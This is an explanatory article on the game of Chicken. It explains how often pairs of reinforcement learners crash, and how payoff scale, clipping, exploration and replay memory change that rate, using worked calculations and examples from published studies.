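# How often deep reinforcement learners crash in the game of Chicken

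## What a crash is and what rate to expect

Chicken is a two-player game that game theorists use to model conflicts in which each side wants the other to back down. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Political scientists have used the game to describe nuclear brinkmanship, and biologists, who call it the hawk–dove game, apply it to animals contesting territory or other resources.

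Machine learning researchers have two programs play Chicken while each learns from experience to raise its own score, then look at how the pair ends up playing. The natural result to report is the crash rate, the share of cases in which neither program swerves, but few papers give it directly. Most report average payoffs, and those that do describe crashes measure them in different ways, so it helps to first work out what crash rate to expect from the payoffs alone.

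### Payoffs and equilibria

Each player picks one of two actions, swerve or straight, without seeing the other's choice. Four numbers then fix the game:

| A player's own payoff | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | R | S |
| Straight | T | P |

In Chicken, the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) uses the same letters for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and labels swerving "cooperate" and going straight "defect". The two games differ only in the order of S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, and P, the payoff when both defect (Hutter, 2020, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*). In the prisoner's dilemma, P is larger than S, so defecting is the best reply whatever the other player does. In Chicken, S is larger, so the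 best reply to a player who goes straight is to swerve.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has two obvious ones: the first player goes straight and the second yields, or the reverse. No crash ever happens in either. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. To find it, suppose the other player goes straight with probability q. Going straight then earns (1 − q)T + qP on average, and swerving earns (1 − q)R + qS. The two are equal when

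(1 − q)(T − R) = q(S − P),

which gives

q* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

Here T − R is what a player gains by going straight against a swerver, and S − P is what it saves by swerving against someone who goes straight. When each player goes straight with probability q*, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. If they randomise independently, both go straight in the same round with probability q*², which is the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium.

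*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) gives the same result in different notation. With R = 1, P = 0, g for the hawk's gain and l for the dove's loss, the result is g/(1 + g − l).

The mixed equilibrium is unstable when two players adapt separately. If one goes straight slightly more often than q*, the other does better by swerving more, which makes going straight still more attractive to the first, and the pair moves towards one player always yielding. Arigapudi and colleagues recount a general version of this result for two large populations matched against each other. If the action with the higher payoff always spreads, then from almost any starting point one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. A single population whose members cannot tell which role they are in ends at the mixed equilibrium instead. Their own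 analysis shows that two populations can also settle in a mixed state, where hawks keep meeting hawks, when newcomers judge the other side from only a few observations.

### Reference rates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses payoffs of R = 0, T = +1 and S = −1, with P = −100 for a crash. Going straight against a swerver gains 1, and swerving against a straight-goer saves 99, so the equilibrium probability of going straight, q*, is 1/100 and the crash rate is 1 in 10,000. *COLA* (2022) also uses −100 for a crash. A physics paper, *Quantum Nash equilibrium in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), provides an independent check. For Chicken with payoffs of 0, ±r and −s, it gives a mixed equilibrium of r/s, which is also 1/100 when r = 1 and s = 100.

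Hutter's payoffs are much milder: R = 30, T = 40, S = 0 and P = −30. The gain is 10 and the saving is 30, so q* is 1/4 and the crash rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. Both papers call their game Chicken, but the expected crash rates at the mixed equilibrium differ by a factor of 625.

Two more tables are useful for reference. Leibo and colleagues print one as a textbook illustration, and Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) use another in their textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

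| Payoff table | T | R | S | P | q* | Crash rate q*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | −100 | 1/100 | 0.01% |
| Hutter | 40 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 1/4 | 6.25% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 11.1% |
| Leibo and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 25% |

Albrecht and colleagues state the value of 1/3. The other entries in the last two columns follow from the formula and do not appear in the papers.

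Players who choose at random crash in 25% of rounds whatever the payoffs, since each goes straight half the time. With the payoffs Leibo and colleagues published, the mixed equilibrium has the same crash rate, so a rate of 25% in that game would not show whether a pair of agents was at equilibrium or had learned nothing.

The other end of the range is 0%, the rate for a settled pair in which one player always yields. Hutter found that two naive learners, which treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, end up there. But a 0% rate could also come from two players who always swerve or who take turns going straight.

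Turn-taking also shows why q*² needs the assumption of independence. Each player goes straight in half the rounds, so multiplying the two halves would give a crash rate of 25%, but the true rate is zero. Albrecht and colleagues give another example, with their own payoffs. An outside device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and privately tells each player its own move. A player told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it has no reason to disobey. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns 4 on average and going straight earns 3.5. Each player goes straight a third of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never crash, and they earn an average of 5 each instead of about 4.67. In a repeated game, a shared memory of earlier rounds can replace the device.

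Averaging over separate experiments can cause the same error. Small differences at the start determine which of Hutter's naive learners becomes the one that yields, so over many experiments each seat goes straight about half the time. Multiplying those averages would again give a crash rate of 25%, even though the agents do not crash at all.

### Learners, episodes and training runs

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a single round of Chicken with nothing to observe, the policy is one number, the probability of going straight. An agent that remembers the previous round needs five numbers, one for the opening move and one for each of the previous round's four possible outcomes. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which introduced a method for anticipating the other player's learning, uses five-number policies for repeated games other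 than Chicken.

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In a deep reinforcement learner, a neural network replaces the few numbers that define a simple policy. The network either produces the action probabilities or estimates the value of each action. Leibo and colleagues trained agents of the second kind, called deep Q-networks, on two grid-world games about gathering and hunting, not on Chicken. These agents pick the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves that let them discover alternatives.

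Much of the evidence on Chicken itself comes from smaller learners. Hutter describes each agent with four probabilities. Lu and colleagues also use policies with very few parameters in this game, although in their own method a neural network chooses those parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses larger learners, training language models on repeated Chicken.

An episode is one play-through of the game, which may last a single round, a fixed number of rounds, or until something ends it. A training run, which many papers call a seed, is one complete training from a fresh random start. The two are easy to confuse because Albrecht and colleagues describe an episode as an "independent run" of the decision process. Each training run produces a different trained pair, and that same pair plays all of the run's test episodes. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment 10 times and Hutter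 100 times.

Self-play means training and testing agents that use the same learning method against each other. Each agent has its own policy, and the two policies may end up quite different. Albrecht and colleagues call this algorithm self-play, to distinguish it from policy self-play, in which a single policy plays against itself. The distinction matters in Chicken because a single policy that cannot distinguish the two seats goes straight with the same probability q on both sides. In a one-round game, it therefore crashes at a rate of q² and cannot reach the arrangement in which one side always yields. The single population that Arigapudi and colleagues describe is in the same position.

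### What the rate counts

The most direct measure is crashes per round. It is the one that q*² predicts.

A crash rate per episode is the share of episodes that contain a crash. It suits games that end when a crash occurs. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two deep Q-learners try to reach their targets without colliding. A collision brings a large penalty and ends the episode, so each episode can contain at most one crash. A crash rate per training run is the share of runs that produce agents that crash. It needs a stated threshold, such as crashing once or in most rounds.

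The crash rate also depends on when researchers measure it. Agents that are still learning make some random moves, and their policies are still changing. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), for example, summarises repeated Chicken over the last 5,000 learning steps, rather than the behaviour of finished agents with random moves switched off.

When each agent has only a few probabilities, a researcher can calculate the chance of a crash exactly. Hutter multiplies out the chances of all four outcomes from the agents' parameters and averages over experiments. Lu and colleagues likewise calculate the value of each policy directly instead of sampling actions. Such exact calculation is seldom practical with a deep network in a game of many steps, so the researcher has to play test games and count the crashes.

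Language models add a complication because they can give an answer that is neither of the game's two actions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* sets the penalty for such an answer one unit below the game's lowest payoff, so the agent does worse than in a crash. Anyone reporting a crash rate for these models has to specify whether those rounds count in the denominator.

An invented example shows how widely crash figures can vary. Suppose a researcher uses Hutter's payoffs, trains ten pairs of agents in separate runs, and tests each pair in episodes of 20 rounds. In eight runs, one agent always goes straight and the other always yields. In the other two, each agent goes straight with probability 1/4, independently in every round.

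| Measure | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Per round, after learning | 1.25% |
| Per round, after learning, if a crash ends the episode | 0.8% |
| Per round, while each agent still makes 10% of its moves at random | 5.3% |
| Per episode, at least one crash | 14.5% |
| Per training run, agents that can crash at all | 20% |

The first figure is the average of eight zeros and two rates of 6.25%. It falls to 0.8% when a crash ends the episode, because the two pairs that can crash then average about 11.6 rounds per episode instead of 20 and count for less in the total. The per-episode figure is much higher because a pair that mixes has only a 27.5% chance of playing 20 rounds without a crash.

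Random moves affect the crash rate most in the eight settled pairs. If each agent picks its action by coin toss in a tenth of all rounds, the agent that has learned to yield goes straight in 5% of rounds and its partner does so in 95%, so they crash in 4.75% of rounds. Over 70% of the crashes behind the 5.3% figure therefore come from pairs that never crash once the random moves stop.

All five figures are computed. If the researcher instead counted crashes in one test episode per training run, only 40 of the 200 rounds, those played by the two mixing pairs, could produce a crash. The expected number of crashes would be 2.5, with a 7.6% chance of seeing none.

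## Setting the payoffs: how reward scale changes the crash rate

If a researcher makes the crash worse and leaves the other payoffs alone, the game changes and q*, the probability of going straight at the mixed equilibrium, falls. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant doesn't change the equilibria, because each player still ranks its options in the same way, but agents may learn differently and end up with a different crash rate.

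### Severity and scale

Suppose one player goes straight with probability x and the other with probability y. If the first player raises x slightly, its expected payoff changes at the rate

(T − R) − y[(T − R) + (S − P)] = D(q* − y), where D = (T − R) + (S − P).

This is the payoff slope. It is positive when the other player goes straight less often than q* and negative when more often. The incentive therefore reverses at q*, and D sets its strength on either side. Multiplying every payoff by k changes D to kD but leaves q* unchanged, while adding a constant to every payoff changes neither D nor q*.

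| Payoff table | q* | D | Payoff slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1/100 | 100 | 1 − 100y |
| Hutter | 1/4 | 40 | 10 − 40y |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1/3 | 3 | 1 − 3y |
| Leibo and colleagues | 1/2 | 2 | 1 − 2y |

Making the crash worse normally changes both q* and D. With T = 1, R = 0 and S = −1, as in the table from Lu and colleagues, q* is 1 divided by the size of the crash payoff. At the mixed equilibrium, a crash payoff of −2 gives a crash rate of 25%, −10 gives 1%, and −100 gives 0.01%. Crashes become rare so quickly that the players are better off on average, with expected payoffs of −0.5, −0.1 and −0.01. Over the same range, D rises from 2 to 100. Varying the crash payoff at a fixed learning rate therefore also changes the size of the learning steps.

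### The naive learner's gradient

A naive learner moves its own parameters in whatever direction raises its payoff. In the simplest case it has one parameter θ, the log-odds of going straight, and a sigmoid function converts this into a probability, x = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so the gradient is

x(1 − x) · D(q* − y).

Hutter derives the naive gradient for an ultimatum game in the same way.

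With the −100 crash payoff and both players going straight 50% of the time, the payoff slope is 1 − 50 = −49. Multiplying by x(1 − x) = 1/4 gives −12.25. Lu and colleagues use a learning rate of 1, so a single update takes the log-odds from 0 to −12.25, and each player now goes straight about 5 times in a million. Both players swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by going straight. But x(1 − x) is now so small that the next update moves the log-odds by only 0.000005. Even after a hundred updates, the crash rate would still be practically zero because learning has stalled.

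Other starting points lead to different outcomes. Lu and colleagues draw random starts from a standard normal distribution and make 100 updates. If two players start one standard deviation either side of the mean, one goes straight 73% of the time and the other 27%. Iterating the one-parameter formula from there, the first update cuts these rates to 1.6% and almost zero. The first player can still recover from 1.6%, and after 100 updates it goes straight about 96% of the time while the other swerves. Lu and colleagues report an average payoff of −0.0 for two naive learners, which is consistent with either outcome, because mutual swerving gives 0, and the +1 and −1 when only one player swerves cancel out over many runs.

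Hutter's payoffs produce smaller updates. When both players go straight 50% of the time, the slope is 10 − 20 = −10, so the first update lowers the log-odds of going straight by 2.5 and each player then goes straight 7.6% of the time. The next update raises the log-odds by about 0.5, so the players are still responding to each other. This is a simplified version of Hutter's experiment, in which the agents have four parameters. Hutter deliberately chose payoffs that differ by well over 1 so that one agent's learning step would noticeably affect the other's gradient.

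Playing the same game with larger or smaller payoffs shows the effect of scale alone. In the table below, both players start with a 50% chance of swerving and make one update at a learning rate of 1.

| Hutter's payoffs multiplied by | First change in log-odds | Crash rate after one update | Crash rate at the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 19.2% | 6.25% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.58% | 6.25% |
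| 10 | −25 | Practically 0% | 6.25% |

For this learner, multiplying the payoffs by k has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by k, so dividing the learning rate by k exactly cancels the change in payoffs. An opponent-shaping agent would also need its look-ahead rate divided by k.

The effect of reward scale is harder to predict for deep learners because many use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of any constant factor applied to the rewards. Lu and colleagues use Adam for the neural network in their method, while their naive learners take plain gradient steps.

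### Scale and exploration temperature

Q-learners estimate the value of each action and need a rule for choosing between actions. Under softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration, the log-odds of going straight equal the estimate for going straight minus the estimate for swerving, divided by a temperature, τ. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes the agent almost always pick the action with the higher estimate. Multiplying every payoff by k multiplies the difference between the settled estimates by k, which affects choices in the same way as dividing τ by k.

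Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out where two such learners settle. Their agents have no memory of earlier rounds and no neural network, and the analysis treats learning as a smooth process driven by average rewards. In the notation used here, the pair comes to rest when

ln(x/(1 − x)) = D(q* − y)/τ

and the same equation holds with x and y exchanged. Above a critical temperature there is only one solution, in which both players go straight equally often. Below it, the pair splits into one player that mostly goes straight and one that mostly yields.

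One of their examples is a hawk–dove game with T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −3, for which q* is 1/3 and the critical temperature works out at about 0.73. Kianercy and Galstyan do not give crash rates, but solving their equations at a temperature of 1 yields these:

| Payoffs multiplied by | First player goes straight | Second player goes straight | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
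| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Practically 0% | About 2 in a billion |

The mixed equilibrium has a crash rate of 11.1% in every row. The learners also crash in 11.1% of rounds at some reward scale between those in the second and third rows. But at that scale they have already split into unequal roles, so the matching rate would not show that they were playing the equilibrium.

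Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, found the same switch in a second model, where two hawk–dove players keep a running score for each action. The parameter α sets how fast old rounds fade from the score, and β multiplies the scores before a softmax choice. In their game, where q* is 1/2 and D is 1, mixed play is stable when α is greater than β/4, and otherwise the pair splits. This agrees with Kianercy and Galstyan's condition if α/β is treated as the temperature.

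Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.04. The threshold is then 0.025, which is below α, so both players keep mixing and crash in 25% of rounds. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. It raises the threshold to 0.05, which is above α, so the pair splits and the calculated crash rate falls to about 12%. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that, with no fading, simulated pairs ended up with one permanent hawk and one permanent dove, even when both players started out identical, because chance differences in play broke the tie.

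Scale matters less for a Q-learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, except for a fixed share of random moves. If the payoffs and the starting estimates are all multiplied by the same positive number, the actions keep the same ranking at every step as they would have had without scaling. Multiplying only the payoffs changes how much the starting estimates matter, which can alter early play.

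In a deep Q-network, larger rewards also mean larger prediction errors, which drive changes to the network's weights. Designers sometimes shrink rewards for this reason. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) multiplies all three terms of each agent's reward, a collision penalty of −3 and two others, by 0.05 because larger factors made training unstable. Using the same factor for every term changes the scale of the reward but not the severity of a collision relative to the other terms.

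### Clipping and normalisation

The first deep Q-networks learned to play Atari games from rewards clipped to the range from −1 to +1, so that one learning rate would work for games with very different scores. Clipping can turn Chicken into a different game, because it makes all payoffs below −1 equal, and likewise all payoffs above +1.

| Payoff table | T, R, S, P after clipping | Effect |
|---|---|---|
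| Lu and colleagues | 1, 0, −1, −1 | Going straight is never worse than swerving |
| Hutter | 1, 1, 0, −1 | Swerving is never worse than going straight |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Swerving is never worse than going straight |
| Leibo and colleagues | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Swerving is never worse than going straight |

In the first row, a player whose opponent goes straight gets −1 whether it swerves or crashes. Going straight is weakly dominant, because it also earns more than swerving when the opponent swerves. A crash becomes an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by swerving alone. The payoff slope is now 1 − y, which is never negative. Two one-parameter naive learners that start with a 50% chance of going straight and make 100 updates at a learning rate of 1 each end up going straight about 92% of the time, and they crash in 84% of rounds. Without clipping, the same pair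 almost never crashes.

With the other three tables, clipping makes T and R both 1, so an agent gains nothing by going straight instead of swerving. A crash rate near zero would then be no evidence of how the agents handle Chicken. Dividing every payoff by the largest absolute payoff before clipping avoids both problems. Lu and colleagues' payoffs become 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −1, and q* is still 1/100.

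Longer games are less sensitive to changes in reward scale, because an agent that yields can still collect a reward later. In the grid world of *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, the agent that gives way still reaches its target and receives only a small penalty for each extra step. If clipping reduced the collision penalty to −1, colliding would still be worse than giving way, but by a smaller margin.

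The effect of clipping depends on the original rewards. The simulated drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) earn 1 for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for a collision, so clipping would not change these rewards. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains cars to join a highway. They earn 1,000 for a successful merge and lose 100,000 for a collision if they are at fault, or 1,000,000 if they are not. Clipping would give all three rewards the same magnitude.

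Any other nonlinear transformation of the payoffs also changes the game. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* models people with prospect theory, in which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. With typical settings, the model raises the size of each gain or loss to the power 0.88 and then multiplies losses by 2.25. If Hutter's payoffs are treated as gains and losses relative to zero, this lowers q* from 25% to about 11%, and the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium from 6.25% to 1.3%. The calculation leaves out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, which would change the result again.

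Normalisation divides rewards by an estimate of their standard deviation, and some versions subtract the mean first. If the estimates are fixed, this only shifts and rescales the payoffs of a one-round game, so q* stays the same. This holds even if each player has its own divisor, because neither player compares its payoffs with the other's.

Most software updates the estimates during training, however, so the scale changes as the agents learn. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, the standard deviation is about 43 when both players choose at random and about 1 when each goes straight 1% of the time. The scaled crash payoff is therefore roughly −2.3 early in training and −99 later. Scaling shrinks the first naive update from −12.25 to about −0.28, which removes the sudden jump to mutual swerving. As crashes become rare, the same payoff differences become larger after scaling, much as if the temperature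 were falling. A settled pair receives the same payoffs every round, so the standard deviation approaches zero and the divisor needs a minimum value.

Subtracting the mean is riskier when a crash ends the episode. Adding a constant c to the reward for every round increases the penalty for crashing in the first of 20 rounds by 19c, because the agent misses the other 19 rounds. A negative c reduces the penalty for an early crash. The drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* continue after a collision, so a crash does not shorten their episodes.

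### Experiments that vary the payoffs

The most direct test uses the snowdrift game, which has the same payoff ordering as Chicken. In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on grids where each had four, six or eight neighbours. Each agent stored its estimates in a table, chose one action to play against all its neighbours, and acted at random 1% of the time. The payoffs were R = 1, T = 1 + b, S = 1 − b and P = 0, with b between 0 and 1. This makes q* equal to b and D always 1, so the experiment varied severity without changing the scale. As b rises, going straight becomes more tempting and a crash becomes less bad compared with yielding.

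Swerving became less common as b rose, but hardly changed over long ranges of b. The agents had formed patches in which neighbours took opposite actions, and these patches survived a wide range of payoffs. With four neighbours, the pattern is a chequerboard. Ding and colleagues' formula predicts that, at a learning rate of 0.5, this pattern is stable for every b above 0.143. Over that range q*² climbs from 2% to nearly 100%, yet no neighbours crash in a perfect chequerboard.

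When each agent has six neighbours, some neighbouring agents must take the same action. At the same learning rate, the formula gives a stable pattern for b between about 0.09 and 0.55 in which straight-goers have only swervers as neighbours, so no one crashes. Above about 0.64, two thirds of the agents go straight in the stable pattern, and a third of neighbouring pairs crash. Ding and colleagues reported the share of agents that swerved, so these crash rates are worked out from the geometry of perfect patterns. Their simulations broadly matched the predicted boundaries, but the patterns often failed to take over when agents learned very fast on the grids with six or eight neighbours, or when agents weighted future rewards heavily and b was high.

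There seems to be no comparable experiment with deep learners in Chicken, hawk–dove or snowdrift games. The closest is *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, in which one deep Q-network learned to go straight and the other to give way. However, the paper kept the collision penalty fixed and gives no crash rates.

Deep learners respond to the size of a collision penalty when they have to avoid an obstacle. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this with PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10, with the other reward settings fixed, cut the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0% at the obstacle size used in training, but only 3 of the 10 training runs at the higher penalty kept more than 20 mm of clearance. This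 fall in collisions cannot be carried over to two learning agents, because the obstacle does not learn. In Chicken, a higher crash penalty makes one player more cautious, which gives the other more reason to go straight.

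## Counting crashes while the agents are still learning

Crash counts are easy to collect during training because the agents already play thousands of rounds. But these counts don't separate crashes in which both agents preferred to go straight from accidents in which an agent that preferred to swerve went straight at random.

### Crashes from random moves

In ε-greedy exploration, ε is the share of moves that an agent makes at random. With two actions, half of these random moves match the agent's preferred action, so the agent plays the other action in ε/2 of rounds.

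Suppose one agent prefers to go straight and the other prefers to swerve. They crash when the second agent goes straight against its preference and the first also goes straight, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − ε/2). If both prefer to swerve, they crash only when both go straight in the same round, which has probability (ε/2)².

| ε | Crash rate if one agent yields | Crash rate if both swerve |
|---|---|---|
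| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 12.75% | 2.25% |
| 0.1 | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| 0.02 | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.50% | 0.0025% |

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call the chance that at least one agent explores the "global exploration". For two agents with ε = 0.1, it is 19%. If one agent normally swerves and the other normally drives straight, random moves change the outcome in 9.75% of rounds. The agents crash in 4.75% of rounds, both swerve in another 4.75%, and swap roles in the remaining 0.25%.

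These figures depend on how a paper defines exploration. If an exploring agent always takes the action it does not prefer, ε = 0.1 gives a crash rate of 9% for the same pair. Ding and colleagues use "exploratory action" in this narrower sense when they analyse stability, although their simulated agents choose randomly between the two actions when they explore.

Many researchers start with a high ε and lower it during training. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) trained teams of agents on StarCraft battles and lowered ε from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes. With that schedule, two agents playing one-round Chicken would crash in 10.6% of all training episodes, even if one of them preferred to yield from the start. They would crash in 0.99% of the last 1,000 episodes.

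Researchers can't tell from the crash rate alone what the agents prefer, even when they know ε. At ε = 0.1, if one agent always prefers to swerve and the other always prefers to go straight, the pair crashes in 4.75% of rounds. The rate is the same if both agents prefer to swerve in 95% of rounds and both prefer to go straight in the other 5%. Exploration causes every crash in the first pair, but 95% of the crashes in the second happen when both agents prefer to go straight. To distinguish these cases, researchers can log each agent's preferred action alongside the action it took, or test the agents with exploration switched off.

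### When random moves change the best reply

Exploration also affects what the agents learn, because each learns against a partner that sometimes moves at random. A partner that prefers to swerve still goes straight in ε/2 of rounds. Going straight is the best reply only if ε/2 is below q*, so ε must be below 2q*.

| Payoff table | q* | Going straight is the best reply to a swerver when |
|---|---|---|
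| Lu and colleagues | 1/100 | ε is below 0.02 |
| Hutter | 1/4 | ε is below 0.5 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1/3 | ε is below 0.67 |
| Leibo and colleagues | 1/2 | ε is below 1 |

With Lu and colleagues' payoffs and ε = 0.1, going straight against a partner that prefers to swerve earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05 on average, and swerving earns −0.05. Two agents that estimate these averages well will both learn to swerve and will crash in 0.25% of rounds. Without the random moves, either agent could gain by going straight.

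Lowering ε can therefore raise the crash rate. When ε is just above 0.02, two agents that both prefer to swerve crash in about 0.01% of rounds. If ε drops just below 0.02, one of them earns more by going straight, and once that agent has switched, they crash in almost 1% of rounds. The switch may take a long time, because the two actions earn almost the same near the threshold.

The threshold assumes that agents know the average payoffs, but real learners estimate them from a limited number of rounds. An agent might keep one estimate per action and move it a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If its estimate for going straight is close to 1, a single crash lowers it to about −9, and the agent starts to prefer swerving. After 22 more tries at going straight without a crash, that estimate again exceeds the one for swerving. With ε = 0.1 and a partner that prefers to swerve, 22 tries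 in a row will be safe about 32% of the time. The agent therefore keeps returning to going straight, even though this loses on average.

The same sensitivity can upset a pair that has already settled into roles. A crash lowers the straight-goer's estimate for going straight by the learning rate times (T − P), and that estimate exceeds its estimate for swerving by only about T − R. If the learning rate is above (T − R)/(T − P), the straight-goer switches to swerving after the yielder goes straight by accident just once. This threshold is about 0.01 with Lu and colleagues' payoffs and 0.14 with Hutter's.

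Ding and colleagues based their stability analysis on a similar idea. In their grids of snowdrift players, a pattern of opposite roles is stable if neighbours' exploratory moves do not change which action an agent estimates to be better. With faster learning, the patterns generally held over a narrower range of payoffs and were more volatile.

Exploration can also determine whether learning settles. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) found that exploration suppressed chaotic learning in a two-state version of Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, and helped the agents reach the mixed equilibrium. In Chicken, however, noise that keeps a pair of agents near the mixed equilibrium causes more crashes, as does a high softmax temperature.

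### Learning from a partner that has changed

A naive learner treats its partner as part of the environment, but the partner is learning too, so the environment keeps changing. This non-stationarity removes the usual guarantee that a single Q-learner will eventually find the best policy. Matignon and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot see its partner's choices cannot tell whether a change in its rewards comes from a new policy, an exploratory move or chance in the game itself. If it adapts too quickly to an exploratory move, its own change of behaviour can unsettle the partner, which they call the alter-exploration problem. Their survey covers games in which all agents share the same reward, but the mechanism does not depend on shared rewards.

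In Chicken, two agents can both go straight because each learned to play against a partner that used to swerve. The invented example below uses Hutter's payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1, with no random moves during the three rounds shown. Both agents have mostly been swerving, which earns 30. Each earned 40 when it occasionally went straight, so both agents' estimates of the payoff for going straight have been rising.

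| Round | First agent's estimates (straight, swerve) | Second agent's estimates (straight, swerve) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 30 | 29, 30 | First goes straight, second swerves |
| 2 | 31.9, 30 | 29, 27 | Crash |
| 3 | 25.7, 30 | 23.1, 27 | Both swerve |

In round 1, the second agent swerves while its partner goes straight and earns 0, which lowers its estimate for swerving to 27. Its estimate for going straight is still 29, because it has not tried that action since its partner changed. It therefore goes straight in round 2 and loses 30, because the first agent goes straight too. The first agent does so because its partner swerved in round 1. After the crash, both return to swerving. Going straight can then earn 40 again, and the sequence can repeat.

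Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, showed that this kind of cycle can continue forever. They analysed an idealised Q-learner that has no memory of earlier rounds and takes infinitely small learning steps. In their version of Chicken, with T = 20, R = 15, S = 1 and P = 0, some starting estimates lead to a pair of actions in which one agent yields, and others lead to endless cycling. The cycling happens because agents update their estimates for the two actions at different rates. At ε = 0.1, an agent takes its preferred action 19 times as often as the other one, so its estimate for the neglected action can stay high long after that action has stopped earning good rewards.

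The cycling depends on both players getting a higher payoff when they both swerve than in their worst equilibrium. This is true in every game of Chicken, because the payoff for swerving together (R) is always larger than the payoff for swerving alone (S). When Wunder and colleagues ran the same game with a gradient learner, play settled into one player yielding to the other. The cycling Q-learners averaged at least 5.7 per round, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium. The paper gives no crash rates for either type of learner.

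Deep Q-networks have a further problem, because they usually learn from a replay memory. The agent stores its past moves and rewards and trains on random samples of them, which makes learning steadier and gets more use out of each round. But when the partner is also learning, many of those samples come from rounds played before the partner changed its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues say the agent is then trying to learn a best reply to every past version of its partner at once.

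A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make in Chicken. Suppose the network's estimate for going straight is the average of all the stored rewards for that action, and its estimate for swerving stays at 30. With Hutter's payoffs, each stored success is 10 above the estimate for swerving and each crash is 60 below it, so one crash cancels six successes. If two agents each have 600 successes in memory from a time when the other swerved, they will crash about 100 times in a row before either prefers to swerve. An agent with no replay memory and a learning rate of 0.1 would switch after at most two crashes. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, one crash cancels 100 successes, so the two agents with 600 stored successes each would crash only about six times before switching.

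Foerster and colleagues tested two remedies. The first weights each stored sample by the probability of the partner's recorded action under its current policy, divided by the probability under its policy at the time. If a Chicken partner used to swerve 95% of the time and now swerves 5% of the time, a stored round in which it swerved gets a weight of about 0.05. A stored round in which it went straight would get a weight of 19, but the researchers capped weights at 2 to limit their variance. This method requires access to the partner's action probabilities, which a competitor might not share. The second remedy adds the training iteration and the current value of ε to the network's input, so that the network can distinguish old experience from new.

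In the StarCraft battles, ordinary replay did better than no replay, despite the outdated samples. Adding the iteration and ε improved results considerably for networks without memory of earlier steps, while weighting helped them only slightly. Both remedies helped recurrent networks less, since these can partly infer the stage of training from what they observe. The agents shared a reward and fought opponents controlled by the game, so the experiment does not show whether replay raises or lowers crash rates in Chicken. Leibo and colleagues took a simpler precaution in their grid-world games and kept only a short replay memory of recent experience.

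### Two deep Q-networks on a grid

The two agents in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* also learned with replay. Reddi and Vinnicombe placed them on a 64 × 64 grid, where each had to cross to the opposite side. Besides the collision and time penalties, an agent received a large penalty for leaving the grid on the wrong side. Each agent's network received images showing the agent's own position, its target edge and the other agent's position, with several recent frames stacked so that the network could detect movement.

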